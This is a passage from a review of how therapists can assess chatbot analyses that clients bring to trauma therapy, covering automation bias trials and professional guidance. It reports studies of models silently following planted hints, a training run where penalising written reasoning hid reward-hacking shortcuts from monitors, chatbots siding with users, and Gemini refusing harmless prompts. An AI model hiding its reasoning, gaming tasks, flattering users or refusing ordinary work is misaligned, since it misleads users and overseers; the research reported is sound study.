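The prediction about exposure is hard to check because some temporary distress is expected even when treatment works. The therapist and client could agree in advance that a PCL-5 total well above the client's starting score after eight sessions would count as getting worse. Even then, they couldn't be sure that the treatment was responsible, since her situation at home may also have worsened. If the client cancels the treatment because of the prediction, she will never find out whether it was wrong.

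The therapist could ask Dan why he shouts, but would only get Dan's version. Meanwhile, the chatbot's guess makes him sound harmless.

None of the chatbot's five sentences mentions the car keys, so the table has no row for them. A man who takes away his partner's keys may be controlling her, and many therapists would want to ask about that before anything else in the entry.

### Omissions

Cooper and colleagues point out that an omission is "invisible to a psychologist who cannot name what is missing". In the example, a therapist who reads the journal entry will notice the keys, but one who sees only the chatbot's reply has no reason to think of them. If the client had never written about the keys, even the entry wouldn't help, and the therapist would learn of them only by asking the right question.

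The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) lists seven ways AI tools fail, three of which help explain what a reviewing therapist may miss. One of these is using a tool for something its developers didn't intend. If a therapist gives a patient record to a tool built to summarise therapy sessions, the summary may look proper but lack critical information.

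A tool can also fail when the correct answer depends on something missing from the input. The letter's example is a diagnostic tool that reads session transcripts and so has no access to the patient's gestures, tone and mood. A therapist who was in the session can supply these, but there may be no witness to what the client's journal leaves out, because nobody else was there when she wrote it.

The third is a false assumption in the request. If a therapist asks for a summary of a patient's relationship with his sister, and the patient has no sister, the tool may invent one. A therapist who knows the family will catch this immediately, even though the therapist's own mistake caused it. Better models should invent such details less often, but no model can include information that it wasn't given.

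### Hidden context

A therapist who compares the chatbot's analysis only with the client's entry can also mistake a detail the client gave the chatbot earlier for a fabrication. In the worked example, the chatbot wrote that the client's father was drunk, though her entry doesn't mention alcohol. But some chatbots use information from earlier conversations, and the client may have told this one in March that her father drank.

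Stored information can also mislead. If the chatbot suggested in March that a client's father had been violent, and she neither accepted nor rejected the idea, it could appear in June as part of her history. The therapist would need the March conversation to see where the idea came from. The reply can also be shaped by instructions that the company gives the model before the conversation begins, which don't normally appear in the chat log.

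The model may also have changed, and companies don't always explain their updates. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes an update to the Gemini app in late August 2026, after which users complained that it refused ordinary requests. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The AI Downside is an anonymous website that collects complaints about AI, so its account is weak evidence of what Google changed. Still, a therapist who tries a client's question in November can't assume that the model is the same one that answered in June.

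Errors that come from training data are sometimes obvious in a single case. In another of the Utah letter's examples, a tool trained on many records of women aged 20 to 40 with postnatal depression suggests that diagnosis for a woman who has never been pregnant. But if a model slightly overdiagnoses personality disorders in people from one background, each diagnosis may look defensible. The Utah letter warns that such harm may only become evident when someone compares large groups of patients. A therapist with 30 clients has too few to make that comparison, and outside auditors have trouble making it because, as Cooper and colleagues note, they often can't inspect commercial models or reproduce their results.

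### Running the question again

A client can check how consistent an analysis is by asking for it again in a new chat with stored memory turned off. The wording will differ, and the interpretation may too. If the dissociative subtype appears in one reply out of five, and the others suggest panic attacks or ordinary stress, the label depended heavily on chance.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, measured this kind of variation with 150 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam. They put each question to six models ten times. Depending on the model, an average of 73% to 96% of the runs gave the same answer. They also tested three rewordings of each question that kept the medical facts the same. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, kept its answer in 90% of the rewordings, but OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model, kept its answer in only 49%. On a question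 about a newborn with a heart defect, GPT-4o mini changed its answer from a hormone deficiency to a missing piece of chromosome after one of the three rewordings. Most of these models are small, and larger ones may be steadier. But replies about a journal entry have more room to vary, because the chatbot isn't choosing from a list of five answers.

Agreement between runs is little proof that a chatbot's analysis is correct, because every run uses the same model and the same client account. An error in either will affect every run. If the client never mentions the car keys, for example, they will be missing from all of the analyses.

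Asking several chatbots is a somewhat better test, but they were trained on similar text and are given the same account. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the reasons that either model gave. Some of that gap may come from different names for the same clue. Even so, a second chatbot that reaches the same diagnosis for different reasons doesn't confirm the first one's reasoning.

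A more informative test is to change one thing and see whether the reply changes. *When conviction outpaces evidence* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 24 scenarios about adult ADHD to examine whether ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao can distinguish stronger evidence from a user's growing certainty. A client could try something similar by keeping her facts the same and replacing "I wonder whether I dissociate" with "I'm sure I dissociate". If the chatbot's reply also becomes more certain, it is responding to her confidence, because she has given it no new evidence.

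She could also describe Tuesday's argument to the chatbot as Dan might. If the chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, as DeepSeek often did with the Reddit conflicts, its support for her is weak evidence that she is right. If it raises concerns about the car keys in both versions, those concerns are a little more convincing, though she wrote both and Dan might dispute the facts. But a woman who has spent years making excuses for a violent partner may find it easy to argue his side and come away believing it, so the exercise is something to do with the therapist, if at all.

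### Why a chatbot's reasons are weak evidence

The client could ask the chatbot to explain its diagnosis of the dissociative subtype. It might reply that she lost track of time and felt about eight years old. The therapist can judge whether these reasons are true and whether they support the diagnosis, but will find it much harder to tell whether they led the model to the diagnosis.

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces the reader and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A reply can be correct, complete and plausible without being faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a checklist can verify the content of a model's answer but not why the model produced it. To test faithfulness, someone has to change the input and see what happens to the answer.

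In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to each answer 100 medical exam questions and explain their reasoning. They then removed the content of one reasoning step at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. Bolla and colleagues similarly deleted the clinical concepts that their six models had cited. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, and 19.2% of the symptom deletions did.

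When several clues point to the same answer, deleting one often changes nothing, even if all of them were used. A doctor who diagnoses appendicitis from five signs, for example, would probably make the same diagnosis from any four of them. So the tests don't show that three-quarters or more of the stated reasons played no part in the answers. Bolla and colleagues accept that their test measures how sensitive the answers are, not what happens inside the model.

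The same problem affects their finding that models cited fewer decisive concepts when they answered consistently, or correctly. The researchers see this as a warning that consistency and accuracy can hide poor reasoning. They may be right, but an answer that varies from run to run will also sometimes change by chance after a deletion, and the test then counts the deleted concept as decisive. In the paper's example, deleting "DiGeorge syndrome" counted as changing the answer, even though the printed case description doesn't mention that syndrome.

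Tests with planted hints are more convincing, because the researchers know what influenced the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The chatbots had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint, but with it ChatGPT chose the named option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A client who adds "my sister thinks it's borderline" to her question may be giving the chatbot a similar hint. The chatbot may then agree with her sister and give the client's mood swings as the reason.

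Many newer models write out their thinking before the visible answer, and a hint missing from the answer often appears there. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the thinking text but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. When the hint was an answer supposedly given earlier, it appeared only in the thinking text in 72.2% of cases. A chatbot's old interpretation of a client could therefore influence a new one without appearing in the reply. By contrast, when the hint was a professor's opinion, it appeared in both texts in 58.8% of cases. These figures are approximate because Young counted keywords.

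An explanation can be partly true even if it omits a hint the model used. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. It also reports an objection by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the reasoning steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. For example, the sister's remark might lead the chatbot to look more closely at the client's moods, and the moods might then contribute to the answer.

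Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google described such a case in October 2026, in Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

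In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of shortcuts appeared in the model's output about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused them to disappear. The run with the penalty was not part of any model that Google released and had nothing to do with therapy, but it shows that penalising what a model writes can remove the evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. Google says this is why it avoids training its models against the systems that monitor their reasoning. A therapist reading a chatbot's explanation cannot know what training pressures shaped it.

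### Stated confidence

If the client asks how sure the chatbot is, it may say 90%. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) explains why this number deserves caution. The model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and it has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do.

Researchers can test a chatbot's stated confidence on questions with known answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that always states 90% but is right only 60% of the time averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get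 by always stating 50%. The most accurate of the 15 leading models tested did not have the most reliable confidence. Several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random but accurately states its chance of being right, even though they answered a reasonable number of questions correctly.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* found that both people and chatbots were mostly overconfident, though the chatbots were more consistently so when they rated their answers afterwards. Claude Sonnet was a partial exception and sometimes underestimated its performance.

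A model's internal activity may be a better guide than its wording to whether an answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an internal signal that tracked fairly well whether a model's answer was right but was almost unrelated to the confidence the model expressed. Adjusting the model's internal activity brought the two closer together. Developers might eventually build this into chatbots, but a therapist with a printed reply can examine only the text.

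All of this research depends on questions with known answers. Weather forecasters learn what "90%" should mean because they find out whether it rained. Nobody has a record of how often chatbots are right when they say that a client has forgotten something frightening her father did, so a clinician can't use past accuracy to judge a percentage attached to that claim.

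## Does review by a clinician catch the errors?

A therapist can have enough evidence to reject a chatbot's claim and still accept it. Suppose a client brings in a page from ChatGPT that attributes her poor sleep and irritability to bipolar disorder. The therapist has eight months of notes that record no manic episodes, but the page is well argued, and they spend the next two sessions on mood swings. No published trial seems to have tested how often this happens when clients bring in their own chatbot analysis. But researchers have planted errors in AI advice to doctors and, in a few experiments, to psychiatrists, and both groups missed many of them.

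### Why a wrong suggestion is hard to ignore

Automation bias takes two forms. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a commission error as following wrong AI advice despite having information that contradicts it, as this therapist does. An omission error is failing to act because the AI did not prompt the clinician to, such as never asking about the car keys because the chatbot did not mention them.

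Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first opinion one encounters, whether it comes from a machine or a person. A therapist who has read "bipolar disorder" in a chatbot's analysis may search the notes for evidence for and against that diagnosis and never ask whether nightmares are keeping the client awake. Distrusting chatbots gives therapists some protection against automation bias, but they can still anchor on what a chatbot wrote.

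Fluent text may make a chatbot's errors harder for clinicians to catch. People tend to read clear, confident prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls this a "fluency trap". The idea is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly.

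People also over-trust machines that offer no written argument. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

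The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. A therapist can accept a chatbot's research claim in a second but may need twenty minutes to find the paper. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes the evidence on whether time pressure makes this worse as inconclusive.

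### The trial with AI-trained doctors

The best-known test with a chatbot is a randomised trial from Pakistan, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) published in *NEJM AI*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and could also use their normal reference sources.

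For 22 of the doctors, the recommendations were free of errors. For the other 22, the researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors listed the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly flawed advice.

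These averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the doctors did equally well with sound advice in both groups, those given flawed advice made the right diagnosis about 62% of the time in the three affected cases, and were wrong about four times as often as doctors given sound advice. Those who were right either resisted the error or never saw it, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

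The trial had no group working without AI, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Doctors in the first group had a correct AI answer in every case. Some of the gap between the groups may have arisen because the second group lacked that help in three cases, not because the errors misled them. Qazi and colleagues attribute the result to automation bias, which probably explains much of it, but measuring how much would require a comparison with unaided doctors.

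The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough, but because everyone had taken the course, it cannot show whether training helps a little. Cooper and colleagues conclude from the trial that awareness of the problem is not enough to protect psychotherapists either, and that protection has to be built into how they work.

### Experiments in mental health

The evidence from mental health is older or smaller, and none of it concerns trauma therapy. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 US clinicians, 89% of them in psychiatry, chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. In 12 of 17 scenarios, they saw a recommendation that seemed to come from a machine-learning model, though the researchers had written it. A choice scored 1 if a panel of five specialists considered it the best, 0.5 if fair and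 0 if poor.

| Recommendation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Incorrect (all versions) | 0.299 |
| Incorrect, with the features of the patient's history behind it | 0.262 |

The correct recommendations did not significantly improve clinicians' choices, but the incorrect ones made them worse. Adding explanations did not prevent this. Scores were lowest when an incorrect recommendation came with four details from the patient's history, presented as the reasons for it. Chatbots usually explain their conclusions similarly. Clinicians were about as confident in their choices when given incorrect recommendations as when given none.

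Clinicians who reported more familiarity with machine learning were less accurate and more confident. Those who called themselves extremely familiar followed the recommendation only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. They may have been less accurate because they rejected good advice as well as bad.

Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, found a similar problem with scepticism. They showed 83 psychiatrists and psychiatric residents summaries and treatment recommendations for a fictitious patient with depression, telling some that an AI had produced them and others that a psychiatrist had. Participants rated the summaries lower when they thought an AI had written them, whether or not the content was right. The AI label also lowered ratings of correct treatment recommendations, but not of incorrect ones. The experiment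 measured opinions of the material, not treatment decisions.

Belief about the author had an even stronger effect in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*. Licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI-written psychological advice from an expert's, and almost 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written, whoever had actually written it. A therapist who distrusts anything from ChatGPT may therefore read a client's printout harshly but accept the same text in a colleague's referral letter.

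Clinicians don't always reject advice they doubt. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice and mostly trusted their own judgment, so the problem varies with the task and the clinicians.

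Experience may explain some of that variation. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave clinicians real case notes, some with software that underlined signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. The published figures imply that these percentages come from only ten decisions. Trainees got none of four right, and trained clinicians got four of six right. Dratsch's study of radiologists is better evidence that experience helps, though even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

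### What may be different in therapy

Most of this evidence comes from general medicine, and therapy differs in ways that could make review better or worse. A therapist has usually known the client for months, while the doctors in the trial worked from a page about a patient they had never met. The therapist can also set a claim aside for a week and then ask the client about it. Both differences should make errors easier to catch.

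On the other hand, a blood test may correct a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis, but no test will correct a therapist who wrongly accepts that a client's freezing comes from her father's drinking. The therapist may keep agreeing with that explanation in every session. The client also brings the analysis herself, and the therapist wants to support her. Telling her that it is probably wrong is harder than overruling text on a screen, and a therapist may let it pass for the sake of the relationship. None of the experiments above included that pressure.

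### What reviewers notice

Clinicians can spot some weaknesses in AI-written text, especially when they have something to compare it with. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) studied internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, in which clients work through exercises online and a therapist replies to their messages. The researchers wrote five fictitious messages from patients with persistent physical symptoms. Psychologists answered each message, taking a median of 18 minutes. The researchers also generated replies with Llama 3.1 70B, run on local computers to protect privacy, and used its first attempt each time, regardless of quality.

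Fifty-four clinicians then rated the replies without knowing who had written them. Average overall quality was nearly the same (4.00 out of 5 for the model and 3.96 for the psychologists), and the model scored somewhat higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08). The raters correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the model's. In their comments, some called the model's replies polished but generic, too empathetic at times, and not challenging enough.

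A therapist who edits a draft could correct those faults. This would be worth doing in trauma work, since a reply that only comforts may help a client keep avoiding the trauma. Cooper and colleagues report a similar pattern from a small study in which trainees in Gestalt therapy rated feedback on one case without knowing its source. A suitably prompted ChatGPT did well overall, but the trainees thought an experienced human supervisor's feedback was better at identifying what needed to improve.

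Neither study planted errors, so neither shows that review catches them. Lamm and colleagues also asked their raters to judge quality and let them read a human reply to every message. A busy therapist with only one good-looking draft has less to alert them to what it lacks.

Review works better when the reviewer has a list of specific things to look for. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) assessed how faithfully therapists delivered cognitive behavioural therapy to people with serious mental illness, using a 60-item scale with items such as whether the therapist set an agenda. Two expert supervisors each rated the same ten sessions, and their agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The small language model that the researchers chose agreed with the experts at 0.46 on 30 sessions. They chose it using those same sessions, so it might do slightly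 worse on new ones.

In this study a model checked therapists, the reverse of what most people imagine, and the researchers recommend it only as an aid to expert review. It could pick out sessions for a supervisor who has no time to listen to all of them. Da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, reviewed 73 sources on such tools and caution that a model's agreement with human ratings does not show that therapists improve. They also cite a meta-analysis in which human supervision had only a small, statistically non-significant effect on clients' symptoms.

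The experts agreed much less when Pillai and colleagues asked them which of two pieces of AI-written feedback was clearer or more useful in practice. Agreement was 0.15 on usefulness and about zero on clarity. The experts rated nearly all of the feedback highly, so the two versions may have been equally good. Still, two therapists reading a chatbot's interpretation of someone's childhood have no 60-item scale to apply, and they may disagree about whether it contains an error.

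### In the loop or on the loop

Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, argue that clinicians should review selected conversations ("on the loop") rather than read them all ("in the loop"). They draw on 352,649 conversations between clients and an AI coach made by Grow Therapy. They cite research on vigilance showing that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. As a chatbot improves, its errors become rarer, and a person reading hundreds of conversations becomes more likely to miss them.

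The system has three layers. Before anyone uses the coach, psychologists write its instructions and test it on simulated clients. The coach may help with reflection and practising skills, but it must not offer diagnoses, change treatment plans or guide trauma processing. It sends questions about these back to the therapist.

During each conversation, a separate language model checks the client's messages for signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence from a partner. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the therapist. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off.

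Afterwards, another model scores every conversation, and clinicians review a selection. They focus on conversations that triggered safety alerts, scored low or ran unusually long, and they also review a random sample of the rest for comparison.

The clinicians found two patterns that a therapist with only a few clients might not have recognised. The safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic symptoms to crisis resources, so the company changed its thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in conflicts with other people, partly because its memory of earlier messages led it to gradually adopt the client's view, so the company shortened that memory. Scult and colleagues report that both changes worked.

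It is unclear how many poor conversations the system misses. Reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones, but the paper does not give the share of conversations flagged, the number reviewed or the error rate in either group. If the software flagged one conversation in ten, the flags would catch only 31% of the poor ones, because there would be nine times as many unflagged conversations as flagged ones. If it flagged three in ten, they would catch 63%.

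All five authors have ties to Grow Therapy. Three are employees, one is an adviser and one collaborates with it on research. The company also saves a great deal of money if clinicians don't have to read everything. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and the vigilance problem is real for anyone with hundreds of transcripts to read. It matters less for a therapist reading one page about a client they know well, because the therapist is more likely to be misled by the page than to stop paying attention.

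None of these layers exists when a client uses ChatGPT privately. Her therapist did not write its instructions, receives no alert if she describes violence at home, and cannot look through the conversations for a pattern of agreement. The therapist also has no part in any safety checks OpenAI runs. Scult and colleagues acknowledge that clients could switch to a general-purpose chatbot but say, without giving figures, that in their experience clients see the benefits of a supervised one. A client whose coach declines to discuss what her uncle did can paste the same question into another app a minute later, and the coach's records will include only its correct response.

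### Which remedies have researchers tried?

The most common proposal is for clinicians to form their own view before they read the AI's. Cooper and colleagues recommend this whenever feasible. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for diagnosis. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing its opinion, and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

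This gives little support for judging first, but the trial was a poor test of its main purpose, which is to help when the AI is wrong. GPT-4 scored about 87% on its own, so physicians who read its opinion first were usually reading a good answer, and the researchers planted no errors. Judging first does leave a record of physicians' initial answers, which let Everett and colleagues see that scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

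If the client opens the session by reading out ChatGPT's reply, the therapist loses the chance to form a judgment first. A formulation in the notes would replace that judgment if the therapist wrote it before hearing the chatbot's.

A second opinion is most useful when the person or model giving it does not know the first one. When GPT-4 saw a physician's answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, despite instructions to disregard them, compared with 3% when it worked alone. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined the same influence in eight models and found that a clinician's reasoning could make the models' later advice better or worse. A therapist who writes "I think she's dissociating, do you agree?" should not count a yes from the chatbot as independent support.

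None of these trials tested a blind second opinion from another person, such as a colleague who reads the journal entry without seeing the chatbot's analysis. Lenz and colleagues only simulated their tiebreaker.

Everett and colleagues also tried structured disagreement, using a system that showed where the physician and GPT-4 agreed and differed, with short criticisms of each diagnosis. In an earlier study with the same cases, physicians had gained no significant benefit from an ordinary version of GPT-4, which suggests that the new design helped. But the physicians in the later trial had more experience with AI, and both groups had access to the comparison, so its separate effect is unknown. In 10% of the cases where the physician answered first, the system failed to show the comparison.

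Warnings from other models have the most direct support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a score based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

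The benefit could be anything from slight to large, and the physicians saw both cues together, so it isn't clear which one helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models flagging the error. They may flag a wrong medical diagnosis, but all three models would base a claim about why a client's father drank on the same few sentences, and a green light could make the therapist more confident in a guess.

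Grow Therapy uses sampling audits, but no trial has compared them with other kinds of review. A single therapist could check a random selection of AI-written summaries against the session notes, though a small sample is a poor test for rare errors. If one summary in 100 contained a serious error, a sample of 30 would have about a one in four chance of including at least one. Even if all 30 were correct, the true error rate could still be close to 10%. Errors in the unchecked summaries would stay in the clients' records.

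## What have professional bodies said about clinical use of chatbots?

Professional bodies agree that clinicians are responsible for any chatbot output they use, and most tell clinicians to check it first. They have given less advice about output that clients bring to therapy, and very little about trauma. Their documents range in authority from official policy to a committee's advice or the opinions of a few psychologists.

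### Who issued the documents, and what force they have

The American Psychological Association (APA) has written about AI for several audiences. In June 2025 it published *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology*, for psychologists who provide care and want to use AI in their work. Its Mental Health Technology Advisory Committee developed the guidance, which covers patient safety, privacy, equity and competence. The *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* followed in November 2025 and deals with products that consumers use. In June 2026 the association added a guide for the public.

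None of these is a formal practice guideline, and Cooper and colleagues write that the association still has none on AI. Its Ethics Code binds members, but the current version dates from 2017, before ChatGPT existed. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) reports that the association is revising the code.

Cooper and colleagues wrote their September 2026 report for Division 29, the APA's psychotherapy division. They state that it is neither APA policy nor a practice guideline, so a therapist who cites it as "the APA's position" is mistaken.

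The trustees of the American Psychiatric Association, a separate body with the same initials, approved its *Position Statement on the Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice* in March 2024. Under the association's rules, a position statement is official policy. An earlier advisory was not official policy, and *APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes the advisory's disclaimer that it did not state the association's position on AI.

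A regulator's advice can matter more than an association's, because a regulator deals with complaints. The New Zealand Psychologists Board's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (updated September 2025) are not binding in themselves, but a disciplinary body may use them to judge a psychologist's competence. The board also warns that a psychologist who faces a complaint can't plead ignorance of how a tool used data.

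The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued its April 2025 guidance letter with the state's professional licensing division. The letter covers therapists from several professions, including social workers and counsellors, but only in Utah. Its two authors disclose at the end that they used Gemini and Claude to prepare it, and they advise therapists to disclose AI use in their own documents.

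Other US licensing boards may be slow to follow. In the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards' article *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, the association's Alex Siegel says that many boards worry about having to write AI rules, don't think they know enough to do it, and would prefer that another agency did. The article presents the views of three psychologists and sets no rules.

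Only members can read the Australian Psychological Society's recent guidelines on AI, but its public summary, *Using AI in psychological practice*, describes the main requirements.

*Top 10 Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Psychology* is a widely shared document that Clinton, Elgier and colleagues wrote as contributors to the Global Psychology Alliance, an international network of psychology organisations. The eight authors include members of the American, Jamaican and Finnish psychological associations. The Colombian College of Psychologists posted the document in May 2026. They write that psychologists from more than 80 countries created the principles together, but according to their method section, they drew the principles from 20 survey responses. They intend the document to support local codes and laws, not to replace them.

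### Advice about the output that clients bring

The American Psychological Association's health advisory comes closest to addressing a client who brings ChatGPT output to a session. The APA opposes using chatbots and wellness apps in place of a qualified professional, but accepts that they may be appropriate as a "supportive adjunct, not substitute" to an ongoing therapeutic relationship. It asks clinicians to raise the subject themselves, help clients set limits on when and how they use chatbots, and regularly review any guidance clients receive from them.

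The association applies the phrase "supportive adjunct" to general-purpose chatbots as well as wellness apps, but the evidence of benefit it cites comes only from products developed for mental health. It sees no consensus that any of these products can provide diagnosis, feedback or, in most cases, even advice. Its example of a suitable use is a socially anxious client who practises introducing herself. Explaining why a client freezes when her partner shouts is a very different task, so the phrase is a weak basis for accepting chatbot analysis in therapy.

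The association also urges clients to tell their clinicians which tools they use, to help clinicians spot guidance that is unhelpful, unsafe or inconsistent with the treatment plan. This is a modest form of the safeguard claim, because it presents review as helpful without promising that it makes the guidance safe. The advisory contains no evidence on how often clinicians spot such guidance. The association also admits that nobody knows what people do when their clinician and a chatbot disagree, which matters for the last of the five conditions, that the client accepts the correction.

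One of its recommendations is that clinicians make sure clients understand the key elements of their treatment plan. This could help even if the therapist never sees the chat. If the client who was in a car crash knows why she has to stay with the memory while she listens to her recordings, she is more likely to recognise a breathing exercise from ChatGPT as an interruption.

The advisory also says that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some people, particularly those in unsafe homes. This applies to many trauma survivors. A therapist who simply tells a client in this position to stop using the chatbot could leave her with nobody to talk to between sessions.

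The public guide is for users. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* lists organising one's thoughts, preparing for appointments and finding ideas to discuss with a clinician among the suitable uses. Suzi Sanford did roughly this when she asked Claude for an overview of her chats before a therapy session. In its news release, the American Psychological Association also advises users to ask for strategies that match research-backed treatments, to prompt the chatbot to challenge their thinking, and to stop AI use from cutting into sleep, work and social life.

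Asking a chatbot to challenge your beliefs is a sensible way to counter sycophancy, but it could backfire in trauma therapy. A client who has just begun to believe that an assault was not her fault might ask a chatbot to challenge that belief. If the chatbot complies, she will get a fluent argument that the assault was her fault, which is the view her treatment is meant to change.

Like the association's advice, the views of the psychologists it surveyed were mixed. About 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, while 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so. The same psychologist might be happy for one client to rehearse a job interview with ChatGPT but worried about another who asks it whether her memories are real.

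### Chatbots that the therapist recommends

The Utah letter covers a client's chatbot only if a therapist has recommended or prescribed it. It does not cover a client who uses ChatGPT on her own initiative, even if she brings the results to every session.

The letter gives more specific guidance than the health advisory on chatbots that a therapist recommends. It says that before suggesting one, the therapist should consider how well the client handles technology and whether she has a history of relying on it too heavily. The therapist should also find out what the chatbot does in an emergency and tell the client where to get help if it can't respond properly. Once the client starts using the chatbot, the therapist should monitor the conversations with her consent. In low-risk cases, regularly discussing how it is going may be enough. At medium or higher risk, monitoring may mean promptly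 reading entire chat logs.

The letter doesn't define these levels or specify which one applies to a client with PTSD. A therapist who takes the cautious view and reads everything will face the vigilance problem that Scult and colleagues raised.

The letter extends a therapist's legal duty to report harm, such as child abuse, to conversations with a chatbot, but only to the extent that the therapist monitors them. A therapist who reads every log may find something reportable that one who relies on discussion never sees. This gives therapists a reason to read less, which is surely unintended.

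### Advice about material that clinicians enter

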